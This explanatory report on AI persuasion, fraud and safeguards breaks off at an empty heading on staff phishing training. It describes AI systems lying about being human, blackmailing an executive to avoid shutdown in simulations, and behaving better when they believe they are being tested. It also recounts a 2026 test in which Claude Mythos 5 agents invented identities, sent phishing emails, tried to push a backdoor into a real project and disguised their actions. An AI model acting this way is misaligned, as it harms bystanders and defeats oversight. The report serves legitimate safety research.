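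A shared AI adviser could cause the same problem without any false data. When Claude had no instructions about which side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If a journal's reviewer, a regulator and a ministry all ask the same model how to analyse a trial, they may well get the same answer and take their agreement as confirmation. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that such a consensus may reflect "the model's priors rather than independent judgment". Twenty human analysts would have disagreed more, and the minister would have learned from their disagreement that the answer depended on the method.

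An official's prejudice may not affect an AI's analysis just because the official mentions it. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested this with data from an earlier project in which many teams studied whether immigration reduces support for social programmes. In that project, researchers who opposed immigration tended to make different analytical choices from the others and get different results. When two AI agents were given the same opinion, their results hardly changed. An AI's analysis could still be biased if the model itself is biased, or if somebody who controls the model has told it which side to take on each choice, as in Anthropic's study.

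### Slow, plural and adversarial

The obvious objection to the mandate example is that a false treatment would have to survive a lot of scrutiny. Governments take months to agree on a policy, other countries reach their own conclusions, and journalists, opposition parties and rival scientists would all be eager to expose a fraud.

The precedents support much of this. Governments in these cases allowed or paid for hydroxychloroquine, mostly for people already in hospital, and none made a useless drug compulsory. Countries also disagreed about the drug. Three days before the United States authorised it, Britain's regulator told doctors not to use it outside trials. The *Lancet* paper was retracted after thirteen days, and the MAHA references were replaced after a week.

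Frightened officials acted quickly, though. The WHO took one day to pause its trial, and the American authorisation came twelve days after the French announcement. Institutions are also easier to persuade to stop something than to force a treatment on people, because stopping looks cautious and officials can reverse it. An AI trying to delay a useful drug would therefore need much weaker evidence than one trying to impose a harmful drug.

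Critics quickly found problems in the MAHA report and the *Lancet* paper because anyone could look up the report's references, and thousands of doctors had a reason to read the paper closely. The fake comments took far longer to expose because only the companies involved knew who had written them. New York's attorney general reported on them more than three years after the net neutrality vote, and the *Los Angeles Times* did so about eight months after the California vote.

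Exposing the faulty evidence also did not always reverse its effects. The WHO restarted its trial, but the MAHA commission kept its conclusions, and doctors had followed the European advice on beta blockers for years before anyone corrected it.

The slowness of institutions protects against harmful new mandates, but it doesn't prevent the defeat of a proposed rule that would save lives. Whoever opposed the California air rules needed only seven no votes to keep the agency from acting.

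## Cases in which AI systems tried to use people without being told to

In nearly all the evidence so far, a person had decided that the AI should influence somebody. Persuasion experiments measure how well an AI persuades people when instructed to, but they don't test whether it would choose to do so on its own. If a very persuasive AI never used that skill without being told to, the danger would come only from the people who control it. But if agents sometimes decide by themselves to deceive people, a company that gives one an ordinary job also faces a risk.

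The evidence comes from only a few cases. In each, a person had given an AI a task, but nobody had told it to lie to or threaten anyone.

### A lie in 2023 and blackmail in 2025

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could operate by itself. During one task, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA and asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

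GPT-4 did less by itself than many retellings imply. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for it, so hiring someone was not entirely the model's own idea, but GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. This was a single conversation, so it shows that GPT-4 could produce such a lie, but not how often it would.

Anthropic ran a much larger set of simulations in 2025, with 16 models from several companies. In the best-known one, an AI agent handling a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling models not to use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

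The researchers had deliberately closed off most of the agent's other options, and they put the affair in a short set of emails where it looked like a clue. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may have been continuing the emails as if they were the plot of one. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared such research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into striking anecdotes.

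Claude Opus 4 also resorted to blackmail more often when it said the situation was real (55% of those runs) than when it said it was being tested (6.5%). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model may behave better when it thinks someone is judging its conduct. A year later, a different belief about being in a test seems to have had the opposite effect.

### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into a practice network it had built and find a protected piece of data. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with hacking. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

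According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and took 17 of the 19 separate actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took no such action in their 44 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent failed to solve the task by permitted means, then chose a real open-source project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer must approve it, so the agent needed the maintainer to accept malicious code.

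In testing, Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to insert a backdoor into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used one account to propose a change and a second to vouch for it. Human attackers had already used the same trick on the maintainer of a program called XZ Utils. The agent also wrote phishing emails to real developers, according to The Record.

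Then a bystander publicly warned that the code looked malicious. The agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the change.

The agent easily managed the first two steps between sending a message and causing harm, because maintainers read proposals from strangers as part of their job. It failed to get the maintainer to agree. Its skill at arguing may have made little difference because the maintainer could examine the code directly, whereas someone chatting about tax policy usually has to trust the AI's claims. Software projects also have many onlookers. An accounts clerk who receives a fraudulent invoice may have no way to check it and no one else looking at it.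 Even with the advantages of a software project, UK AISI judged that the agent came close to succeeding in several cases.

The activity began on 25 July, but the Institute's security team did not notice it until 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team then stopped everything within about an hour. The Institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

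A government body disclosed the incident and admitted that its own monitoring had been poor. GitHub, the website that hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt by the AI companies, but that seems unlikely given these details.

The nine runs, 21% of the 43, were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. This made bad behaviour easier in later runs, so the rate might have been lower if each agent had worked in isolation.

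### Whether the agent knew the maintainer was real

The agent called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. But it had also written that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In August UK AISI said it could not be sure what the agent had believed.

Two months later, the Institute's researchers tried to find out by replaying the events in a simulation. An agent on a long task can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the agent's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person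 outside the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue, and separately asked it whether the attack would harm anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

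Information about harm changed what the model said about the attack but not what it did, while a flat prohibition stopped the attack in most runs. This is mildly reassuring when people know in advance what to forbid, but less so otherwise. Models are trained to avoid harm because nobody can list every harmful act beforehand.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was simulated. It pointed out that the maintainer used AI coding tools and welcomed contributions, but both are common among real developers. Sometimes it argued that the maintainer could not be real because a legitimate exercise would never require deceiving an uninvolved person. This reasoning was circular, since it assumed that the attack was part of the exercise.

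All the clearly bad arguments supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on. The researchers take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion makes its plan acceptable. They think the motive was probably to complete the task. Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain the bad arguments.

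The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was a real person, so a confused model would also have made most of its mistakes by concluding that they weren't. A better test would include a task that the agent could complete only if the person were real, to see whether it then made the opposite mistake.

Anthropic provided stronger support in September, when it assessed four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. In one, Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

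In July, Anthropic said that the models in these incidents seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

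Anthropic offered some reassurance about those four incidents because no agent had worked with others or concealed its actions. In the UK AISI incident, agents did both, and Anthropic's separate assessment of it, published in October, is accordingly harsh. Constantin quotes the assessment as calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment", and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the phrase "a severe form of dishonesty" from it.

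Anthropic also found that UK AISI's instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which left the agent with little or no legitimate way to succeed. UK AISI acknowledges the error but says that agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions.

### The same temptation for other models

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated security exercises to test whether other models would do the same. Each gave the agent a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to break into it. The agent could keep trying, give up, or attack outsiders. The table shows how often it reached the final stage of an attack on an outsider, which was trying to deliver malicious code. Agents often created false identities in the process, though they did not always have to persuade a human reviewer.

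| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
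| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

The reasons come from what the models wrote while working, which may not fully explain their behavior. GPT-5.5's zero might not hold where deceiving someone is easy, because it mostly held back when it expected the attack to be too difficult. The zero for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of room for text in most runs. It had created a false identity in 27% of them.

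UK AISI had already reported on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model targeted outsiders in about a third of runs, despite instructions that prohibited such attacks. But in 89% of runs it also wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated. The runs show that the model will ignore limits on its task, which is a problem in itself for a system that people trust with their email. They don't show that it would deceive a real maintainer, because it had usually worked out that nobody was there.

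But a model's claim to be in a simulation should not excuse what it does next. Mythos 5 said that real people were part of a simulation. OpenAI has found signs, in 0.76% of internal use, that its models think they are in a simulation when the work is real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing around it is real.

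The newest Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Anthropic partly credits training, because it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the model had not trained on. UK AISI's researchers point out that the newer models also suspected more often that someone was testing whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that recognises such a test may behave well for that reason, as Claude Opus 4 seems to have done in the blackmail simulations.

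Both explanations could be true, and the present data can't separate them. In Anthropic's own reconstruction, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time on a security task with no permitted solution. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time, compared with 1% and 0.3% respectively in UK AISI's exercises. The tests count different behaviour and involve different temptations, so neither set of figures shows how often a model misbehaves in general.

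### Why an agent might do this

The test set-up probably made the behaviour much more common than it would be in an office. UK AISI removed the usual safeguards, gave the agents a hard and sometimes nearly impossible task, and asked them to hack something. Hacking exercises reward devious thinking, and human players can see where the exercise ends. But nothing in the set-up suggested inventing a second developer to vouch for the first. Customers will also give agents impossible tasks and internet access, mostly without meaning to.

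**Confusion about what was real** explains less than it seemed to in the summer. It fits one of Anthropic's other incidents fairly well, in which an experimental model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. But even there, the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. In the case of Mythos 5, confusion does not easily explain the 16 additions, because an agent that had merely misunderstood should have stopped once it had the facts. Also, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the attack continued, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

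**Over-eager pursuit of the task** fits the evidence best. Everything the agents did, including lying, served their assigned task, and when Mythos 5 gave up, it was usually because the attack looked impractical. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning that found a way to continue, though they admit their evidence is indirect. Anthropic searched its training records for the cause and found examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more common during training. That counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which each reward for a finished task makes such reasoning a little more likely.

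A **stable disposition** would be more worrying, but the term could mean two things. One is an aim of the AI's own, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The 2026 incidents offer no evidence of such an aim, and the blackmail simulations offer a little, in a story written to bring it out. The other is a habit of deceiving outsiders whenever a task gets hard. Mythos 5 had this habit, at least in security exercises, since it tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs across 100 varied scenarios.

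The maintainer would have faced the same false accounts under any of these explanations. Which one is right matters more for predicting what happens next. An agent that is only overeager to finish its task should leave people alone once the task is done, and a clear prohibition should usually restrain it. An agent with a hidden aim of its own could wait for months and choose a less careful maintainer.

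Järviniemi and colleagues tested only security challenges, and UK AISI has found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. But a lot of ordinary work also requires a particular person's approval. An agent that can't pay a supplier without a manager's approval has a reason to persuade the manager, or to invent a colleague who has supposedly checked the invoice. Whether it would do so is a separate question from whether it would attack a software project, and could be tested without any hacking.

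## Safeguards in the model and at the company that runs it

The company that runs an AI model has several chances to stop a deceptive message before anyone receives it. It can train the model to behave better, check requests and answers, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and restrict what an agent can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats training, checks on the running model and action against accounts as separate layers, and one may catch what another misses.

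### Refusals and honesty

After a model's initial training on text, developers can train it further by rewarding it for refusing to write a phishing email or for leaving false urgency out of a sales pitch. This makes such responses more likely but does not give the model a fixed rule, so a model that refuses a request may comply when the user rewords it.

This training gave little protection in at least one older model, GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively with its safeguards as without them.

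Refusals sometimes stop the worst requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Claude refused to name real people as militants. Naming them could have led the security forces to act against them. The operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Claude also objected to the political bias in a scheme for scoring the station's staff, so the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

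OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be harmless or abusive depending on the context. Persuasion is especially hard to judge, because a message that gets a diabetic to attend a check-up may use the same warm tone and deadline as one that gets her to pay a fake clinic. A model that refused to write both kinds of message couldn't help a health service remind patients about their check-ups.

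Requiring the model to tell the truth helps, but GPT-4o could still promote conspiracy theories by choosing true facts that pointed to a false conclusion.

### Whether a model admits that it is an AI

Developers can also train a model to say that it is an AI when someone asks. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating this as a behaviour of the model itself. The behaviour would then carry over to any product a company builds with the model, even one without an AI label.

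UK AISI's *RealityTest* measured how reliably models do this. The researchers asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say if they were unsure whether they were talking to a person. Only 31% of the questions were direct. Other people asked "Are you married?", suggested a video call, or requested a cupcake recipe, which a chatbot is more likely than a bank clerk to provide. People were less direct in dating situations, presumably because a direct question might offend a real match.

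The researchers then put these questions to 17 text models and six speech models. The text models admitted to being an AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 13% of conversations and its later GPT-5.1 in 86%, so developers can apparently make models much more likely to admit to being an AI.

But anyone who builds a product with the model can easily undo the improvement. With the sentence "Never say you are AI" added to their instructions, models admitted to being an AI only between 3% and 27% of the time. Claude Opus's rate fell from nearly 90% to below 5%. Even without such an instruction, models were less likely to admit to being an AI in scams than in customer service, although scam victims need the truth more.

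The wording of the question also explained more of the variation in the answers (26–37%) than the choice of model did (10–18%). A developer that tests only "Are you an AI?" will therefore learn little about how its model answers a lonely person who asks more tactfully.

Models may also hide that they are AI without being told to. Wynne tested eight leading models in *Is This a Bot?* and found that seven claimed to be human when this helped with the task, much as GPT-4 did with the TaskRabbit worker. All eight concealed that they were AI when explicitly told to. Diep (2025) gave 16 open models professional roles in *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*. The models disclosed that they were AI in response to the first question 30.8% of the time as a financial adviser but only 3.5% of the time as a neurosurgeon.

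Developers have a reason to let customers stop a model from disclosing that it is an AI, because a game character should be able to stay in character. But a fraudster can write the same instructions as a game designer. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. The studio had told Claude never to disclose that it was automated. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages under more than 4,700 invented identities to at least 25,000 people.

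The studio also paid real people to make video calls, so a suspicious user could see a live face. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few conversations, Claude did recognise the harm in its reasoning, including harm to people who had disclosed a serious illness, but it stayed in character.

A model that always answered honestly would have made this business much harder to run. Honesty would do less to prevent persuasion by argument, because voters in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments changed their views even though they knew a chatbot was trying to persuade them.

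### Filters on requests and answers

A filter, or classifier, is usually a smaller AI model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. It can block a message or flag it for someone to review. Unlike a refusal, it does not depend on the main model's judgement.

Fraudulent conversations are rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that a filter catches 95% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 conversations, it will flag about 101, of which about one will be fraudulent. A company that blocked every flagged conversation would block about a hundred honest users for each fraudster.

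The same filter is much more useful for judging a whole account. In a hypothetical example, an honest user would have about two flags after 200 conversations, while someone who did nothing but fraud would have about 190. A novelist writing about a confidence trickster might also collect many flags, so a person should review an account before closing it.

Filters work best when a developer can list what to block. Anthropic reports that its biology filters forced people doing high-risk virus research to use its weaker models, but did not stop research on toxins that could lead to either medicines or poisons. The company concluded that a filter can't separate the two when the user's intent is unclear. Persuasion is even harder to filter, because almost any subject can be part of a fraud.

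### Closing accounts

Companies also look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or dozens of websites run from one place. When they find an operation, they ban its accounts and often share what they learned with other companies and the police.

OpenAI banned accounts that posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). In August 2026 the company banned a network in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and fake police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

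In one of Anthropic's cases, an operator who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic used Claude to look for informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur military units. Claude helped identify people with money troubles or separated families, wrote to them in the local dialect and translated their replies. The operator offered some of them payment. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

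The table compares five influence operations. Anthropic stopped the first three. OpenAI stopped the last two, which Antoniuk (2026) describes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

| Who ran it | What the AI did | Who it reached |
|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote articles for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 | Few signs of real readers |
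| A Turkish technology company | Helped to build a system that ran about 1,000 fake accounts, aimed at Malaysian voters | No evidence that it spread to real communities |
| A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and posts for a radio station | Listeners to daily FM broadcasts |
| A Russian group behind a fake research centre in Latin America | Wrote internal reports, fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings | Some false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials |
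| An Iranian group using seven fake journalists | Improved articles and pitches to editors | Readers of about a dozen outlets, which ran nearly 100 articles |

The operations that reached the most people relied on a radio station, real editors or local staff. Those that relied on fake accounts and websites mostly failed, which fits the evidence that getting attention is harder than producing text. The Russian group's employees in Latin America did honest research and, as far as OpenAI can tell, had no idea whom they were working for.

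Bans may do less damage to such operations than the reports suggest. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Losing the account would be a nuisance, but the group could write these without ChatGPT. However, its reports to the superior gave OpenAI an unusually full picture of the group's activities, which OpenAI could share with the authorities.

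Bans can also come late. The Iranian group's articles appeared over about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026. Anthropic learned of the radio operation from outside investigators. It found a Kenyan campaign after OpenAI tipped it off about someone who had returned after an earlier ban. That person was using both companies' models, so a ban by one company would not have been enough to stop them.

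Nobody knows what share of malicious accounts the companies find or how much harm the bans prevent. A company can count the accounts it closes, but not the ones it misses or the people who would otherwise have lost money.

### Limits on what an agent can do

An agent needs tools to act on its own, and the company or customer running it decides which tools to provide. They might let the agent draft emails but not send them, write only to people on an approved list, or spend up to $50 without permission. Ordinary software can enforce these limits. For example, a payment system can reject any unapproved transfer above $50, whatever argument the agent makes.

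A limit on new contacts reduces the number of people an agent can approach. If each person has a 0.1% chance of complying, an agent limited to 20 new people a day has about a 2% chance of finding a helper each day. It would still reach 5,000 people in 250 days and would almost certainly have found a helper by then, so the limit helps mainly by giving somebody time to notice what it is doing.

There is little direct evidence of how much these limits reduce harm, but the July 2026 incident, in which UK AISI's agents had open internet access, shows what can happen without them. Removing the agents' email tool would have made little difference, because an agent with an unrestricted browser can open its own email account. Restricting the agents to a list of permitted websites would have been a much better safeguard.

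Asking a human to approve each important action also has weaknesses. Someone who gets 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, and the agent usually writes the explanation that the person relies on. Approval is a better safeguard when requests are rare and the person sees the actual invoice or message instead of the agent's summary.

The main obstacle to adopting these limits is that they make agents less useful. For example, a sales agent can't sell much if it isn't allowed to write to strangers.

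### Manipulation as a condition of release

The largest developers have safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the steps they will take before releasing a model that has one. The developers disagree about whether manipulation belongs on that list.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models with manipulative abilities "that could be misused to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) described this as part of its effort to stay ahead of emerging risks.

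Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps manipulation as one of three areas of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Google tests a new frontier model before first releasing it to outsiders. If the model reaches the threshold, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and support that judgment with a written safety case. It must also be satisfied that the model is adequately protected against theft.

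This is a real but loose condition. The threshold is not numerical, Google decides for itself what is acceptable, and Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the threshold "exploratory". The threshold also applies to people misusing a model. A model that manipulates people on its own initiative would come under Google's separate rules on misalignment.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks. The first version, from 2023, had tracked persuasion and barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards. The tracked categories now cover only abilities that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

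That reading of the evidence is defensible, since most measured effects on opinion fade and no single conversation can harm thousands of people. But investigators find misuse only after it has begun, and they are least likely to notice slow harm to many people. A test before release would at least show whether a new model was much more persuasive than the last.

Anthropic left persuasion out for a different reason. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it recognised the potential risk but said the ability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Experiments since then have weakened that reason. Anthropic has revised the policy several times, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. The company's usage rules separately ban fraud and influence operations, and it enforces them by closing accounts.

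The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may reduce these differences. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code's description of harmful manipulation includes influence over large populations and over people who make high-stakes decisions.

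Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. In Europe, OpenAI therefore has to assess a risk that it no longer tracks in its own framework. Under the code, each company proposes its own standard for acceptable risk and must explain it to the EU's AI Office.

### Testing before release

To learn how persuasive a model is, a developer has to try it on people, and small differences require a lot of them. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

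n = 16σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings (a measure of how widely they vary) and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With this many people, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Suppose σ is 25 points and the developer wants to know whether a new model is 2 points more persuasive than the old one. Each group needs 2,500 people, so the comparison needs 5,000. Repeating it for three subjects in three countries, as in the DeepMind studies, would take 45,000. At £3 per person, this would cost £135,000, which a large developer can easily afford. Finding the time is harder, because companies release new versions every few months and may change a model days before launch.

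Counting a model's manipulative tactics costs much less than running experiments with people. A developer can have the model talk to simulated people and use another AI to check its messages for appeals to guilt or fear, or for false urgency. Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link between how often a model used such tactics (its propensity) and how much it influenced people (its efficacy), so they propose measuring the two separately. They point out that if the counts did predict influence, they could replace many of the human experiments.

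The proposal is sound, partly because the two results call for different responses. A developer should retrain a model that often manipulates people without being told to. Retraining may not help much if the model rarely does so but is very effective when instructed, and the developer then needs to watch accounts closely and protect the model from theft.

Neither measure captures exactly what its name suggests. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their efficacy figure includes people who were persuaded by good reasons, so a model that became better at explaining pensions would score as more dangerous. The propensity measure counts known tactics, so it can miss a model that misleads people with carefully chosen facts.

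Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it said it was being tested, and a propensity test would make a model that behaves like this look safer than it is. Efficacy tests are less vulnerable to this problem, since the researchers tell the model to persuade and then measure the effect on real people. A model could still hold back on purpose, but it would have to appear to be trying.

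### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards disappear when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer, without an account the company can close or a filter it controls. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the weights, so it remains after release, but researchers have repeatedly removed it with a small amount of extra training.

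This matters more for persuasion than for abilities that only the largest models have, because a model small enough to run on a laptop can be trained to persuade about as well as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Open models also affect what careful companies do. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can already do, because one more release adds little danger if equally capable models have few safeguards. This is reasonable for any one release, but it allows the least careful developer to lower the standard for the rest. Google writes that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

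## Safeguards for the people and institutions being targeted

No AI company monitors a criminal who runs an open model on a laptop, so the people who receive the messages need defences that work whichever model wrote them. They can do little about the first two steps towards a harm, reaching someone and getting their attention, because almost anyone can send an email with an urgent subject line. Most of their safeguards work later, when someone is deciding whether to agree, is about to act, or could still stop a colleague's mistake.

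### Labels and warnings

A label saying that the speaker is an AI does little to reduce persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some learned that an AI had written it, some believed that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The message was about equally persuasive in all three cases.

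*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. A third group also saw the AI's instructions, which included the side it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Opinions in that group moved by only 6.3 points.

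The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of them knew even without a label. A label might help more on a dating app, where the false identity is the main deception.

Showing people the AI's instructions works only if whoever runs the AI is honest about them, and a fraudster won't be. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general warning that a school or a phone company could give. The warning was that chatbots can sound confident, may have been told to persuade, and may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it reduced the AI's effect on political opinions by 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference.

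This is a good result for a few sentences of text, but the AI did not move opinions very far even without the warning, and the warning reduced the shift by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People also read the warning just before the conversation, so the experiments did not test whether it would help against a fraudulent call months later.

### Learning the tactics in advance

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion as they do to a disease, by first meeting a weakened form of it. He called this inoculation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a modern version in which researchers used YouTube ads to show about 5.4 million people 90-second videos about manipulative tactics.

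Trials of inoculation have had mixed results. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) sorted the tactics used in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 13 groups, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. They then ran an experiment with 749 Americans, some of whom learned about the tactics, practised spotting them, and read a reminder that a claim can use such tactics and still be true.

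Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were, on a seven-point scale. The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar subjects and barely changed for familiar ones, probably because people who know the facts have less need to look for tricks.

Inoculation may therefore help a person who hears about an unfamiliar investment or medicine. It would probably help less against an AI that persuades with carefully chosen facts, or against a calmly worded forged message from a manager asking for a routine payment.

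### A second AI that watches the first

People may benefit more from help during the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool in which a separate AI reads a chatbot's messages and an animated dog warns the user about manipulation. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them or pushed a particular brand.

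People followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time without the tool. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. Neither a briefing beforehand nor warnings that people had to answer in writing had a significant effect. With only about 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

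An AI can also help people recognise scams. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) found the largest improvement for fake job offers. But people under 25, who were the worst at spotting these, were less receptive to the help.

A second AI can become too suspicious of true claims. Guo and colleagues also gave their briefing to language models, and it made OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini much better at telling true claims from false ones. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the tactics without the reminder that persuasive claims can be true, it trusted true claims less and became worse at telling them from false ones. Adding the reminder solved the problem. A scam checker also has to read private messages, which is a good reason to run it on the user's own device.

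### Training staff to spot phishing

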